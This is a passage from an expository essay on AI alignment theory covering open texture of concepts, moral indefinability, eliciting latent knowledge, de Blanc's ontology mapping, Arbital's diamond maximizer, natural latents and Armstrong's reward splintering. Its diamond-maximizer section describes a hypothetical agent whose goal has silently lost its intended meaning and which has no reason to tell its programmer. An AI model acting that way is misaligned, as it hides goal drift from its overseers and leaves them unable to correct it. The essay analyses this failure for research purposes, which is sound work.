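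Lawyers have long known about open texture through the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who took the idea from Waismann. In Hart's best-known example, a rule forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but a court may have to decide whether it covers electric wheelchairs or, these days, hoverboards. Ogleznev notes that such borderline cases are much more ordinary than the ones Waismann imagined. They still show that when a word's meaning doesn't settle whether it applies to a new case, somebody has to decide whether to extend it.

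*Metis AI* (2026) applies Hart's idea to tasks that people might give to AI systems, and singles out those in which a norm does not determine how it applies to new cases. Following Wittgenstein, it holds that a community's continuing practice, not the text of a rule, settles what the rule means in a new case. If so, a system could study the text of a law and every past judgment and still not learn what the court will decide about hoverboards, because the court has not yet settled the matter. The system might predict the decision, but its prediction would not have the court's authority.

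### Moral concepts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks open texture affects ethics as a whole. He uses the term "moral indefinability" for the claim that no ethical theory both gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma and is as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as we would like.

Ngo gives two main reasons. First, moral intuitions evolved to help people coordinate in small groups, under selection pressures that sometimes conflicted. Evolution gave people responses to familiar kinds of events rather than a general procedure, so there is little reason to expect consistent answers about enormous populations or tradeoffs more extreme than those in ordinary life. Second, moral intuitions rely on concepts with open texture. We know roughly what it means to be alive, but viruses, fires, embryos and AI systems are hard to classify. Ngo doubts that anyone will ever find exact criteria for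 contentment or boredom, let alone for the other experiences that people find morally significant.

This becomes a practical problem when somebody tries to maximize a precise theory. Ngo observes that a committed utilitarian would look for edge cases that push welfare to extreme values under whatever exact definition she had adopted. He compares her to an unsafe AI system. The definition might agree with everyone's judgements about ordinary lives, but a maximizer would apply it to cases those judgements don't cover.

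Ngo objects to defining the good as whatever people would agree on after long reflection under ideal conditions, because he thinks there is no single correct way to idealize a person. Somebody has to choose which experiences to give her, how much to increase her intelligence and in what order to present the arguments, and different choices could lead to very different ethical beliefs. He still thinks reflection is usually a good way to find out what to do.

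One reader asked Ngo how moral indefinability differs from the familiar point that morality is hard to define. The two differ if there is no definition to find, but neither of Ngo's reasons quite proves that. An evolved mixture of intuitions may turn out to be reconcilable, and Ngo himself takes seriously Derek Parfit's view that secular ethics is still young. He suspects that the disagreement is about whether moral claims are more like facts or tastes. If they are like tastes, we shouldn't expect a complete theory of ethics, just as we wouldn't expect a principled theory of which foods Ngo enjoys.

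Armstrong describes what he calls morally underdefined situations, in which people don't know how to apply their values. His historical example is the secession of southern states from the United States, which began in 1860. The Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had settled whether a president could actively prevent it. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to stop it. Both positions extended earlier precedents, and Armstrong thinks those precedents did not single out either one.

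A reader objected that nothing in such a situation is undefined, because any configuration of the universe is precise. Armstrong agreed, and said that the gap is in people's moral intuitions. The world can be completely definite even where we have no verdict about it, as with the water at 450 °C, which has an exact temperature and pressure.

### Whether a correct extension exists

Some philosophers would accept all of these examples and still deny that any verdict is missing. They think there can be a correct answer about whether a word applies to a case, even if its users have never considered that case. Their best examples are words for natural kinds, such as gold. Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new sort of radiation, and thought we would then have to modify our definition. But on the view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed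 in the 1970s, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples that people call gold. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so they could settle the matter by counting protons, and they would be discovering the answer rather than inventing it.

Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they say it can work only in worlds with the same natural divisions as ours. Science is also only one of the purposes for which people classify things. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, a biologist groups them with oranges, and neither is mistaken. Supercritical water illustrates the view's limits. Chemistry settles that it is water, because it consists of H₂O molecules, but even further research into the molecules wouldn't settle whether it is liquid.

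Waismann's examples don't always make clear which kind of doubt he had in mind. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticizes him for not properly separating semantic points (what a word means) from epistemic ones (what someone can know). If a cat came back to life, there might be no answer to whether it was a cat, or it might be an animal that biologists don't yet understand.

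The same disagreement arose among AI researchers after the Alignment Research Center published a report on eliciting latent knowledge. The report describes a hypothetical model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show, and a second program, the reporter, that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?" People can check the answers in easy cases, and they want the reporter to be right in cases too complicated for them to judge. The approach is attractive partly because these questions are factual, so the reporter would only have to learn human concepts, and people could apply their own values to its answers.

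*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives reasons to doubt that concepts and values can be separated so neatly. Its argument starts by assuming that someone has found an automatic method of producing reporters with two guarantees. First, a reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, although it may wrongly answer no. Second, it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set, which contains the cases that people can judge perfectly.

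1. The method produces a reporter from the easy cases, and the reporter answers yes in some new case.
2. That answer must be right, so we can add the new case to the easy set.
3. We apply the method again to the larger set, and continue for as long as it can find new cases.

If the process stops only when no cases remain, the reporters will together answer every question correctly, however strange the situation. The essay argues that this is implausible, because extending a concept to strange situations depends on what people want. In its example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organizers could reasonably have adjusted the categories in several ways, and they chose among these according to their goals. If all such choices depend on goals,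 a reporter that gets them right must have learned about human values from examples that contained only value-neutral facts.

A method that stopped in time would avoid this conclusion, but the essay argues that such a method would also need to know people's values. People have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so a program must know something about those goals to recognize when this happens. The essay does not present this as a proof of impossibility.

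Readers found several weaknesses in the argument, including one in its use of repetition. Suppose the question is whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short, simple essays. A method guaranteed to answer one new case each round could do so by deleting a blank space from the end of an essay that was slightly too long. In the next round it could delete two. The easy set would grow forever without including any essay with new content. The argument's defenders accepted that the method might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving some percentage of the remaining cases.

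The reader who raised this point also argued that a safe method could not answer every question correctly from a limited set of easy cases. We can always imagine two situations that share the same easy cases and correct answers but differ in the correct answer to some further case. A perfectly safe reporter would have to answer no there. The defence was that the same reasoning would make all learning from examples impossible, although people clearly learn each other's concepts from a few examples. That is true, but people manage it because they find some generalizations more natural than others, as gradient descent in effect favours b = 0, and such a preference can be reliable but is not a guarantee.

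The most damaging objection is that the argument changes its subject halfway through. It first considers only questions that have an objective answer in every case under consideration, which excludes unclear cases such as a diamond that somebody has ground to dust inside the vault. But the problem it later raises is that the reporter would have to settle unclear cases. If the foreign pilot is an unclear case, the perfect reporter never has to classify him. If he is a clear case, he has a correct classification that the reporter could in principle find without consulting the organizers' goals.

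A reporter could also give a third answer, "ambiguous". One reader pointed out that a planner could then aim only for states in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. The reporter would not need to locate every boundary.

Another reader doubted that a method would need to know much about people's values, beyond what the easy cases reveal, to stop in time. The reply was an example in which a robot surgeon turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would work perfectly, but it would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original, and rotating a dog or a diamond harms neither. So a program that had to recognize when a change goes too far would apparently need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds.

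The dog example shows that knowledge of values would be useful, but not that there is no correct answer. Once the owner hears that the dog will starve, she easily rejects the operation. She wanted a dog that can eat and had never needed to mention it, so this is a failed presupposition, as in the case of the patient in acid. The organizers of the paragliding event, by contrast, still had to choose even though they already knew that the pilot was experienced and had no local licence.

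### Information or a decision

More information can help people find the correct extension of a concept if one exists, but otherwise somebody has to make a decision. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates two similar tasks. It argues that human values do not define a unique and unchanging target, so people have to specify what they want an AI system to be aligned with. Even after they have chosen, the target may be difficult to infer, because behaviour is incomplete evidence of what someone values. More observations can help with this inference, but people still have to make the choice themselves.

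A rough way to tell the two situations apart is to describe a state as fully as possible to the people whose goal it is and see whether they still hesitate. With the mirrored dog, one sentence about food settles the question. With the imperfect copy of a person, many people would probably still be unsure after seeing every scan. The test isn't conclusive, because a moral realist, who believes in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, can say that the remaining doubt is ignorance of such a fact. But until she has a way to find that fact, she has to choose what an agent should do, just like someone who thinks there is no such fact. They still disagree about whether the choice could be mistaken and whether it makes sense to keep looking.

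Either situation can be mistaken for the other. Someone who thinks they lack information, when in fact the concept doesn't settle the case, will keep collecting examples. They may then treat an answer as a discovery when it only reflects how the learning method works, as b = 0 did. The opposite mistake leads people to debate the definition of a healthy dog when they should be asking what the dog can eat.

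New cases are also harder to settle when a concept is part of a goal than when it is only used for description. Shapiro and Roberts list the usual ways people deal with a new case: agreeing to include or exclude it, letting the word take on several meanings, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". New terms are often enough for someone who only wants to describe a family. But an agent with the goal of helping mothers would still have to know which of the women to help, and how much weight to give each woman's interests if they conflict.

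The decision may also have to come before the agent acts. The paragliding organizers could decide the pilot's status on the spot and change their minds the next day. Armstrong worries about situations where a huge benefit and a huge loss are both possible, and where somebody discovers only afterwards that an important argument was overlooked. For example, death might be ended by making imperfect copies of people's brains. The copies would then be the ones judging whether the change had been a good idea, and their standards might have changed along with their memories.

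## How a change of model leaves a goal without a meaning

A goal can stop applying when the agent adopts a different model, even if the world hasn't changed. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the motion of atoms. The agent then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not be part of the basic description at all. The region is as warm as before, but the new model may not contain the input that the utility function needs.

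The agent cannot compare plans until it has a utility function for the states of its new model. De Blanc thought such agents need a definite procedure for producing that function, and he offered a first attempt at one.

### Mapping the new model onto the old

Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and u the agent's utility function, which is defined only on states in O₀. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ from each state in O₁ to a corresponding state in O₀, so that the agent can give a new state s the value u(φ(s)). If the correspondence is uncertain, φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the value of s is the average of u over that distribution.

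Most maps would be useless, so de Blanc needs a way to choose among them. He wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match them up exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should match them up almost exactly. He expects some resemblance because both models describe the same reality.

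He makes this precise for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A second table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has the same actions and sensors in both models.

A good φ lets each model simulate the other. This requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With both maps, the old model can predict the effect of an action in a new state.

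1. Use φ to translate the new state into old states.
2. Use the old table T₀ˣ to predict what the action does to them.
3. Use φ⁻¹ to translate the result back into new states.

The prediction should be close to what the new table T₁ˣ gives directly. The new model should also predict the old one in the same way, and the two models' sensor readings should match after translation.

De Blanc measures the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), where P is the distribution in the model itself and Q is the simulated one. The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under P. A program adds up the divergences over all states and actions in both directions, and searches for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total. The search does not use the utility function.

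### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so u is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

The search program ended at different maps from different random starting points, so the table below gives the best map from ten runs. The last column uses a second utility function, which is not de Blanc's, to show how averaging works. In this function, u is the number of the place, counted from the left.

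| New place | Old place according to φ | Value if only the right end counts | Value if u is the place number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end, as most people would expect. The sensor readings are the reason φ gets this right. If φ gave the new right end a probability p of corresponding to some other old place, the old model would predict the reading "right end" there with probability only 1 − p, while the new model predicts it with certainty. The divergence would grow without limit as p approached 1.

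The sensors do not distinguish the places in between, and the models cannot simulate each other exactly there. In the old model, an agent that moves right from the third place is certain to reach the end. To simulate this, φ⁻¹ puts the agent in the new model's fourth place with probability 0.715 and in its middle place with probability 0.283. One move right then takes the agent to the end only if it started in the fourth place, so the simulated agent reaches the end with probability 0.715 instead of 1. This adds about half a bit to the total error. No map can remove all such errors, because crossing the old model's four places takes three moves and crossing the new model's five takes four.

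De Blanc observes that φ and φ⁻¹ nearly undo each other, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. Translating the middle place into the old model and back gives the middle place with a probability of only 0.28, and otherwise almost always one of its neighbours. An agent with a goal about the exact middle of the corridor could not rely on this translation.

In the old model, the right end and the place three steps from the left end are the same place, so u doesn't record which one the programmer meant. In the new model they are different places, and de Blanc allows that someone might, at a stretch, prefer to stand one step short of the end. If the programmer chose the right end because of a power socket three steps from the left wall, the fourth place in the new model would be correct. The method picks the fifth because the agent's sensors happen to detect ends and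 not distances.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also doesn't cover continuous models, models with different time steps, or an agent that gets new sensors.

### Objections to the method

One reader of de Blanc's paper doubted that an agent would have to construct φ at all, because evidence for a new ontology usually suggests how the old one fits into it. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities as well as a limit on them. Under that rule, two velocities of half the speed of light add up to 0.8 of it, while everyday velocities add up almost exactly as they did for Newton. This is a good point about physics, where scientists expect a new theory to explain why the old one worked. It is less helpful for an agent whose model changes through training, because there may be no record of how the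 new states relate to the old ones.

The reader's main objection was that u(φ(s)) may not be what the agent wants even if φ is correct. Suppose a robot believes the world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to be as far along it as possible, so u(x) = x. It then learns there are really a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position was a block of ten new ones. Positions 90 to 99 now all have the value 9, so a robot that uses u(φ(s)) has no reason to go beyond 90, although it presumably wanted to reach the end.

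The reader suggested starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible utility function on the new states. The robot would adopt the most probable function whose average over each block of ten equals the old value of that block. If the prior gives smooth functions higher probability, that function could be the straight line (y − 4.5)/10, where y is the new position, and the robot would go to 99. A second reader replied that de Blanc's φ can be uncertain, which also smooths out jumps, as in the corridor, where the middle place gets 2.5 in the last column. But φ depends only on how well the models predict each other, so any smoothing is a by-product.

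The first reader called the source of the prior "meta-preferences", meaning preferences about which utility functions to have. These might favour symmetry and simplicity as well as smoothness. But sometimes no mathematical property would be enough. Suppose a robot is averse to risk with one resource and then discovers a second resource that its designer had never heard of. Nothing in the old utility function determines whether it should also be averse to risk with the second, and either answer could be reasonable. The designer has to decide, or accept whatever the robot does.

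### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, devised a problem with as clear a goal as possible. The task, described in *Diamond maximizer* on Arbital, an explanatory website he founded, is to write a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Because this goal is so simple, any remaining difficulty cannot be due to the complexity of human values.

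Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through one attempt that starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its sensor readings. A programmer knows what the outputs of these programs mean, because they are predictions of the readings. But no general rule exists for finding diamonds in the internal workings of an arbitrary program, even one that contains a perfect model of the world.

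Suppose the programmer therefore restricts the agent to hypotheses she can interpret. She knows about atoms but not nuclei, as a physicist might have in 1900, so every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Her utility function counts the atoms of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four other atoms of type 6. The agent weighs the hypotheses by how simple they are and how well they predict its sensor readings, and takes the action with the highest expected count.

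In our universe, this agent would eventually see the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses directly describes a universe with quantum physics, but some describe an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. According to Arbital, the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the data would be one of these. The agent would then regard the diamonds in its laboratory as data in a computer. It would try to make more diamond in the universe outside the computer, and it isn't clear what that would lead it to do.

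The agent would behave in the same way if it could consider worlds made of quarks but its utility function gave all of them the same value, c. Let Q be the set of those worlds and F the set of worlds in which carbon atoms are fundamental. The expected utility of an action a is then

P(Q)·c + Σ P(w)·u(w, a), with the sum over the worlds w in F.

If the agent's actions don't affect which kind of world it is in, the first term is the same for every action, so only the second term can influence its choice. Suppose the probability of F is one in a trillion. One action would make a million tonnes of diamond in a quark world and none in a world with fundamental carbon. Another would make a single diamond, but only in a world with fundamental carbon. The agent takes the second action, and would do so however small the probability of F was.

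Unlike the agent in the corridor, this one never has an ontological crisis, because its utility function assigns a value to every hypothesis it considers, so it can always choose an action. The programmer can no longer connect the goal to the world, but the agent has no reason to tell her.

### What rebinding would require

Most people would expect an agent that wanted diamonds, on learning nuclear physics, to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it and that a bond is a sharing of electrons. It would then go on counting as before. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's φ is arguably a candidate, but only for small models with a known list of states.

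Rebinding would first require models whose parts designers can identify. Arbital suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses written in a causal language that has explicit objects and categories but is rich enough to describe any universe. The simplest accurate model might then already have a category for diamond. Another program would have to find that category, and find it again each time the model changed. It could search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for a structure that fits a description of diamond.

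When neither method gives a single answer, the agent could ask its programmers. But it would first have to identify them, and "programmer" is also a term in the old ontology. If the agent had learned to think of programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it might not be able to identify them in a new model that contains only quantum fields.

Limited computing power may be a more urgent reason to solve this problem than new physics. An agent with limited computing power would not model everything in atomic detail. It might think about an aeroplane in terms of wings when it studies lift, and in terms of atoms when it studies corrosion. Such an agent could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they consist of, and its utility function would still no longer refer to anything in its model.

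One commenter on the Arbital page called the problem an artifact of the diamond example. The goal is so simple that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which would be hopeless for any realistic goal. In the commenter's view, an agent that learns from experience what a word like "programmer" refers to could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its other beliefs. The commenter did accept that getting agents to care about things outside themselves is a real problem.

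This objection is strong against the example of the agent with the numbered atoms, since designers now usually let AI systems learn their concepts from data. But relearning a concept is not enough when the new model draws a distinction among the old examples and those examples don't settle whether it matters to the concept. This can easily happen, as a description of carbon shows.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

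Arbital's example of a search by description is to look for objects made of six small things of one kind, six of a second kind and six of a third. These are presumably electrons, protons and neutrons, and the description fits carbon-12, the most common form of carbon. But about 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron. A program that applied this description strictly would fail to count roughly one atom in twenty in an ordinary diamond, because those atoms either are carbon-13 or have a carbon-13 neighbour. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons, so it includes these atoms.

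Arbital's example is carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12 but is heavier and radioactive, and about half of it turns into nitrogen within 5,700 years. Someone who wants diamonds for their hardness could treat it as carbon, while someone who wants them to last for ever might not. A programmer who knew only about atoms could not have stated a preference, because her model did not include neutrons.

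De Blanc's method would still give an answer. If the agent had the sensors and actions of an ordinary chemist, carbon-14 would behave almost exactly like the old model's carbon, so φ would presumably map one to the other. The agent would then count carbon-14 diamonds toward its goal, although nobody had decided that it should.

When the concept is "person", such decisions are moral. Arbital compares the carbon-14 case to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something we should care about a great deal. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds have parts. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human, can plan and feel empathy, and lacks recursive language. Even if we knew all of this exactly, we would still have to decide how much the combination matters. Anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would be making that decision,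 perhaps without noticing.

The comparison is imperfect because people had met chimpanzees long before they knew anything about the frontal cortex, so chimpanzees were already an unclear case in the old ontology. The new model mainly gave people new terms for arguing about them. Carbon-14 is a purer example, because the question could not arise until the model changed.

Arbital suggests separating the formal part of rebinding from the choice about unclear cases. An agent should at least be able to carry its goal over to carbon-12 in a universe with no other kind of carbon, and to recognize which cases it needs to ask about. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the name covers several problems that need different solutions. In some, the new model describes the same thing in more detail, as when subatomic particles replace atoms. In others,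 the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a gesture is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. A goal may also have nothing to rebind to. If an agent has to find someone's sister and learns that the person has no sister, the best translation of the goal is to drop it.

### Values at a high level

The diamond maximizer's goal lost its meaning because it referred to the lowest level of the maximizer's model, which was the level that changed. Human goals mostly don't have this problem because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, those goals belong to high-level models.

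Some people feel that physics threatens their values, and wonder what room there is for love, or even for people, in a universe of atoms and empty space. Arbital treats this as a human case of the same problem. Evolution gave us desires along with a built-in way of representing other people, and the desires respond to that representation, not to a description of the same person as atoms. On this account, people are distressed because they look for what they value in a description where they have no way to recognize it.

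An agent that keeps both levels has to connect them, and Demski and Garrabrant note that this is hard. Models at different levels don't line up exactly and may contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since the high-level model is known to be an approximation, or it may be a sign that one of the models needs revision. In a footnote, they add that they would also like to be able to say what happens to values if the high level itself changes radically.

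People do go through changes at the high level. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor, goes to church and has chosen an occupation that the Bible approves of. Then she stops believing in God. Her beliefs about atoms stay the same, but she loses her reasons for much of what she does. She may keep helping the poor and justify it by a theory of the common good, but see no further point in going to church. Her old goals did not cover the loss of her faith, so she has to work out which of them she still holds.

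### Concepts that must survive translation

It would be useful to know in advance which concepts a new model must contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations but the agent doesn't observe directly. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same observations with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses. Alice and Bob can also represent the same agent before and after a change of model.

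The result concerns two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate parts of a gas. It uses three conditions.

- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to all combinations of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things.
- Mediation: each agent's latent Λ explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)·P(X₂ | Λ).
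- Redundancy: someone could work out the value of Alice's latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent with both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. Once we know the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, by mediation. By redundancy, we can calculate Alice's latent from either of them, and the two calculations always agree. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

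The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, since once X₁ is known, learning it again adds no information about X₂. He can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Under these assumptions, natural latents are therefore the only ones certain to survive a change of model.

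Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. Any moderately large part of a gas at equilibrium gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of distant parts are almost independent. The theorem applies to de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal if its quantum model makes the same predictions about the parts of the gas as its classical model did, and explains how those parts are related. Some function f of the new latents Λ then gives the old temperature, and the agent can evaluate its goal as u(f(Λ)), with f in the role of φ. The theorem shows that f exists, but the agent still has to find it.

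The conditions never hold exactly in practice, and Wentworth and Lorell show that the result tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. They imagine someone who flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another thousand flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer from the other. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the answer to within 0.12 bits.

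Many useful quantities are not natural latents, and some pairs of observations don't have one. If X₁ and X₂ are normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, the only quantity that can be worked out exactly from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is a constant, which doesn't explain the correlation. In another example, from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the temperature of a bathroom determines both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. The temperature explains the connection between them, but nobody could read the exact temperature from a mirror. If both changes happen at about the same temperature, the concept that survives is coarser and only records whether the room is above or below that temperature. The post offered a general proof that such a coarser latent exists whenever a looser version of the conditions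 holds. One step of the proof turned out to be invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

The agreement condition is a greater obstacle for an agent in an ontological crisis, because agents usually change their model when the old one has made wrong predictions. The theorem can still apply to the part of the world that the old model predicted correctly, such as the chemistry of carbon. The theorem would be more useful if nearly equal predictions were enough, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that in general they are not. Two agents can make almost identical predictions and have natural latents with very different contents. One reader wondered whether this was a defect, since a single experiment can decide between two theories and rightly change the concepts that scientists use. Even if it is not, the agent has less assurance that its goal will survive such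 an experiment.

A more general theory, by Sam Eisenstat, covers whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* explains it with an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to keep the pile of fetched notebooks as small as possible for any combination of questions. The best arrangement puts material relevant to several questions in shared notebooks. Differential equations, for example, get their own notebook, which clerks use for questions about both fluids and animal populations. Eisenstat proves that any two arrangements close to the minimum contain roughly equivalent concepts. *A summary of condensation* shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this theorem.

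There is also some practical evidence that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, and that researchers find concepts familiar to humans inside neural networks. But those networks learn mostly from text and pictures that people made, so they may have picked up our concepts from us. Finding the concept of a chair in a system that had learned only from, say, particle detectors would be stronger evidence.

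A concept that is certain to survive a change of model may still not be the one a goal needs, because the concept an agent arrives at depends on which observations or questions it starts with. If X₁ and X₂ are the chemical reactions of two chips from the same diamond, the natural latent is roughly the element, and carbon-14 counts as carbon. If they are measurements of the chips' density and radioactivity, the latent also includes the mix of isotopes. Both concepts would carry over to a better theory of the nucleus, so someone still has to specify which one the diamond maximizer's goal was meant to refer to.

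## The two failures compared in one formalism

Strong optimization and a new model can each leave a goal with several possible meanings, and Stuart Armstrong's "generalised models" describe both in the same terms. Armstrong's slides list ontological crises and Goodhart problems among many examples of what he calls splintering. An ontological crisis is the splintering of a model of physics, and a Goodhart problem is the splintering of the assumption that the measure matches the desired behaviour. The slides don't separate extremal Goodhart from the other kinds, but his definitions can be used to do so.

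### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features. An environment is a combination of values of those features, and E is the set of environments in which the model holds. Q gives the model's predictions. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the actual environment is in the set E₁, given that it is in the set E₂.

In the ideal gas law, for example, F contains the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. Q comes from the law, so anyone who knows three of these values can calculate the fourth. One mole of any gas at 300 K in a one-litre container should have a pressure of 24.9 bar. E contains the conditions under which the law is accurate, such as ordinary temperatures and pressures. E is like a concept's range of application, but for a whole model.

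Armstrong wanted a description loose enough to cover very different kinds of model, because an agent in an ontological crisis may have to move between them. Newtonian mechanics describes objects in a fixed space as time passes, while general relativity makes time part of the structure of space. But both allow someone who knows some facts to work out others, and Q records only these inferences. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a critique by a category theorist, points out that two sets of equations that make the same predictions therefore count as the same model. The critic approves, since requiring a particular way of writing equations would limit which models the formalism could cover.

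Armstrong later dropped E and gave everything outside it a probability of zero. This simplifies the mathematics but removes the distinction between impossible states and states that the model doesn't cover. Extremal Goodhart leads to possible states that the model doesn't cover, so the original version with E is more useful here.

### Refinement, refactoring and splintering

A new model M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} is a refinement of M if it meets two conditions. First, it must cover everything that M covers, meaning there is a map q from some set of new environments, E\*₀, onto the old environments in E. Second, Q\* must be at least as good as Q on those environments by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Like de Blanc's φ, q goes from the new model to the old one, but Armstrong's definition includes no procedure for finding q.

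The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by adding features that differ between gases, such as the volume that a mole of the gas's own molecules takes up. For a one-litre container holding a mole of gas at 300 K, it predicts a pressure of about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. The two containers are different environments in M\*, but the map q ignores the extra features and sends both to the same environment in M.

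An example that Armstrong borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries* shows what a refinement does to a goal. A factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into rubes, which are smooth red cubes containing palladium, and bleggs, which are furry blue eggs containing vanadium. Suppose the factory has 50 of each and an agent's reward, R, is meant to count the rubes. The agent's model has two features, colour and shape, and E contains only factories in which every object is a red cube or a blue egg. The designer defines R as the number of red objects because a camera can detect colour easily.

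A refactoring of R is a reward R\* for the new model that agrees with R wherever the two models overlap:

R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every e\* in E\*₀.

There are usually many refactorings. Suppose M\* adds a feature for the metal inside each object, and that in E\*₀ all the red cubes contain palladium and all the blue eggs contain vanadium. Then

R\* = α·(red objects) + β·(cubes) + γ·(objects containing palladium)

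is a refactoring for any weights with α + β + γ = 1, because all three counts are the same.

The weights can be negative. In one of Armstrong's examples, the reward is the number of cubes, plus half the number of smooth objects, plus half the number of objects that stay dark when the lights go out, minus the number of red objects. Rubes have all four properties and bleggs have none, so the formula gives 50 + 25 + 25 − 50 = 50, the correct total. But if somebody painted the bleggs red, it would give 0.

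Some refactorings are absurd. A reward could count every red object except one particular rube that the factory hasn't received yet, and it would agree with R on everything so far. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which approximately agree with R on E\*₀ and have a simple definition in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters a reward if it leaves no natural refactoring or, more often, several that disagree somewhere in E\*. A single feature can splinter too, by the same definition applied to a reward that is 1 when the feature has a certain value and 0 otherwise.

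New features don't always splinter a reward. If the agent learns to distinguish red from reddish purple and blue from bluish purple, the reward doesn't splinter as long as every cube is on the red side and every egg is on the blue side. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives a more gradual example, in which an AI system gets a reward whenever someone clicks a button to say they are happy with a conversation.

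- The system adds a feature for the person's initial mood. This improves its predictions of the clicks and leaves the reward alone.
- It adds a feature for smiling, and finds that people who click nearly always smile. The reward could now refer to either, but it hardly matters which.
- It meets people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. Now the reward itself has splintered.

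Learning more can also resolve a conflict between rewards. Armstrong imagines a system that is rewarded for making people happy and for enforcing the law, and then meets a case where it cannot do both. If it discovers that its programmers' approval explains both rewards, it can use approval to decide the case.

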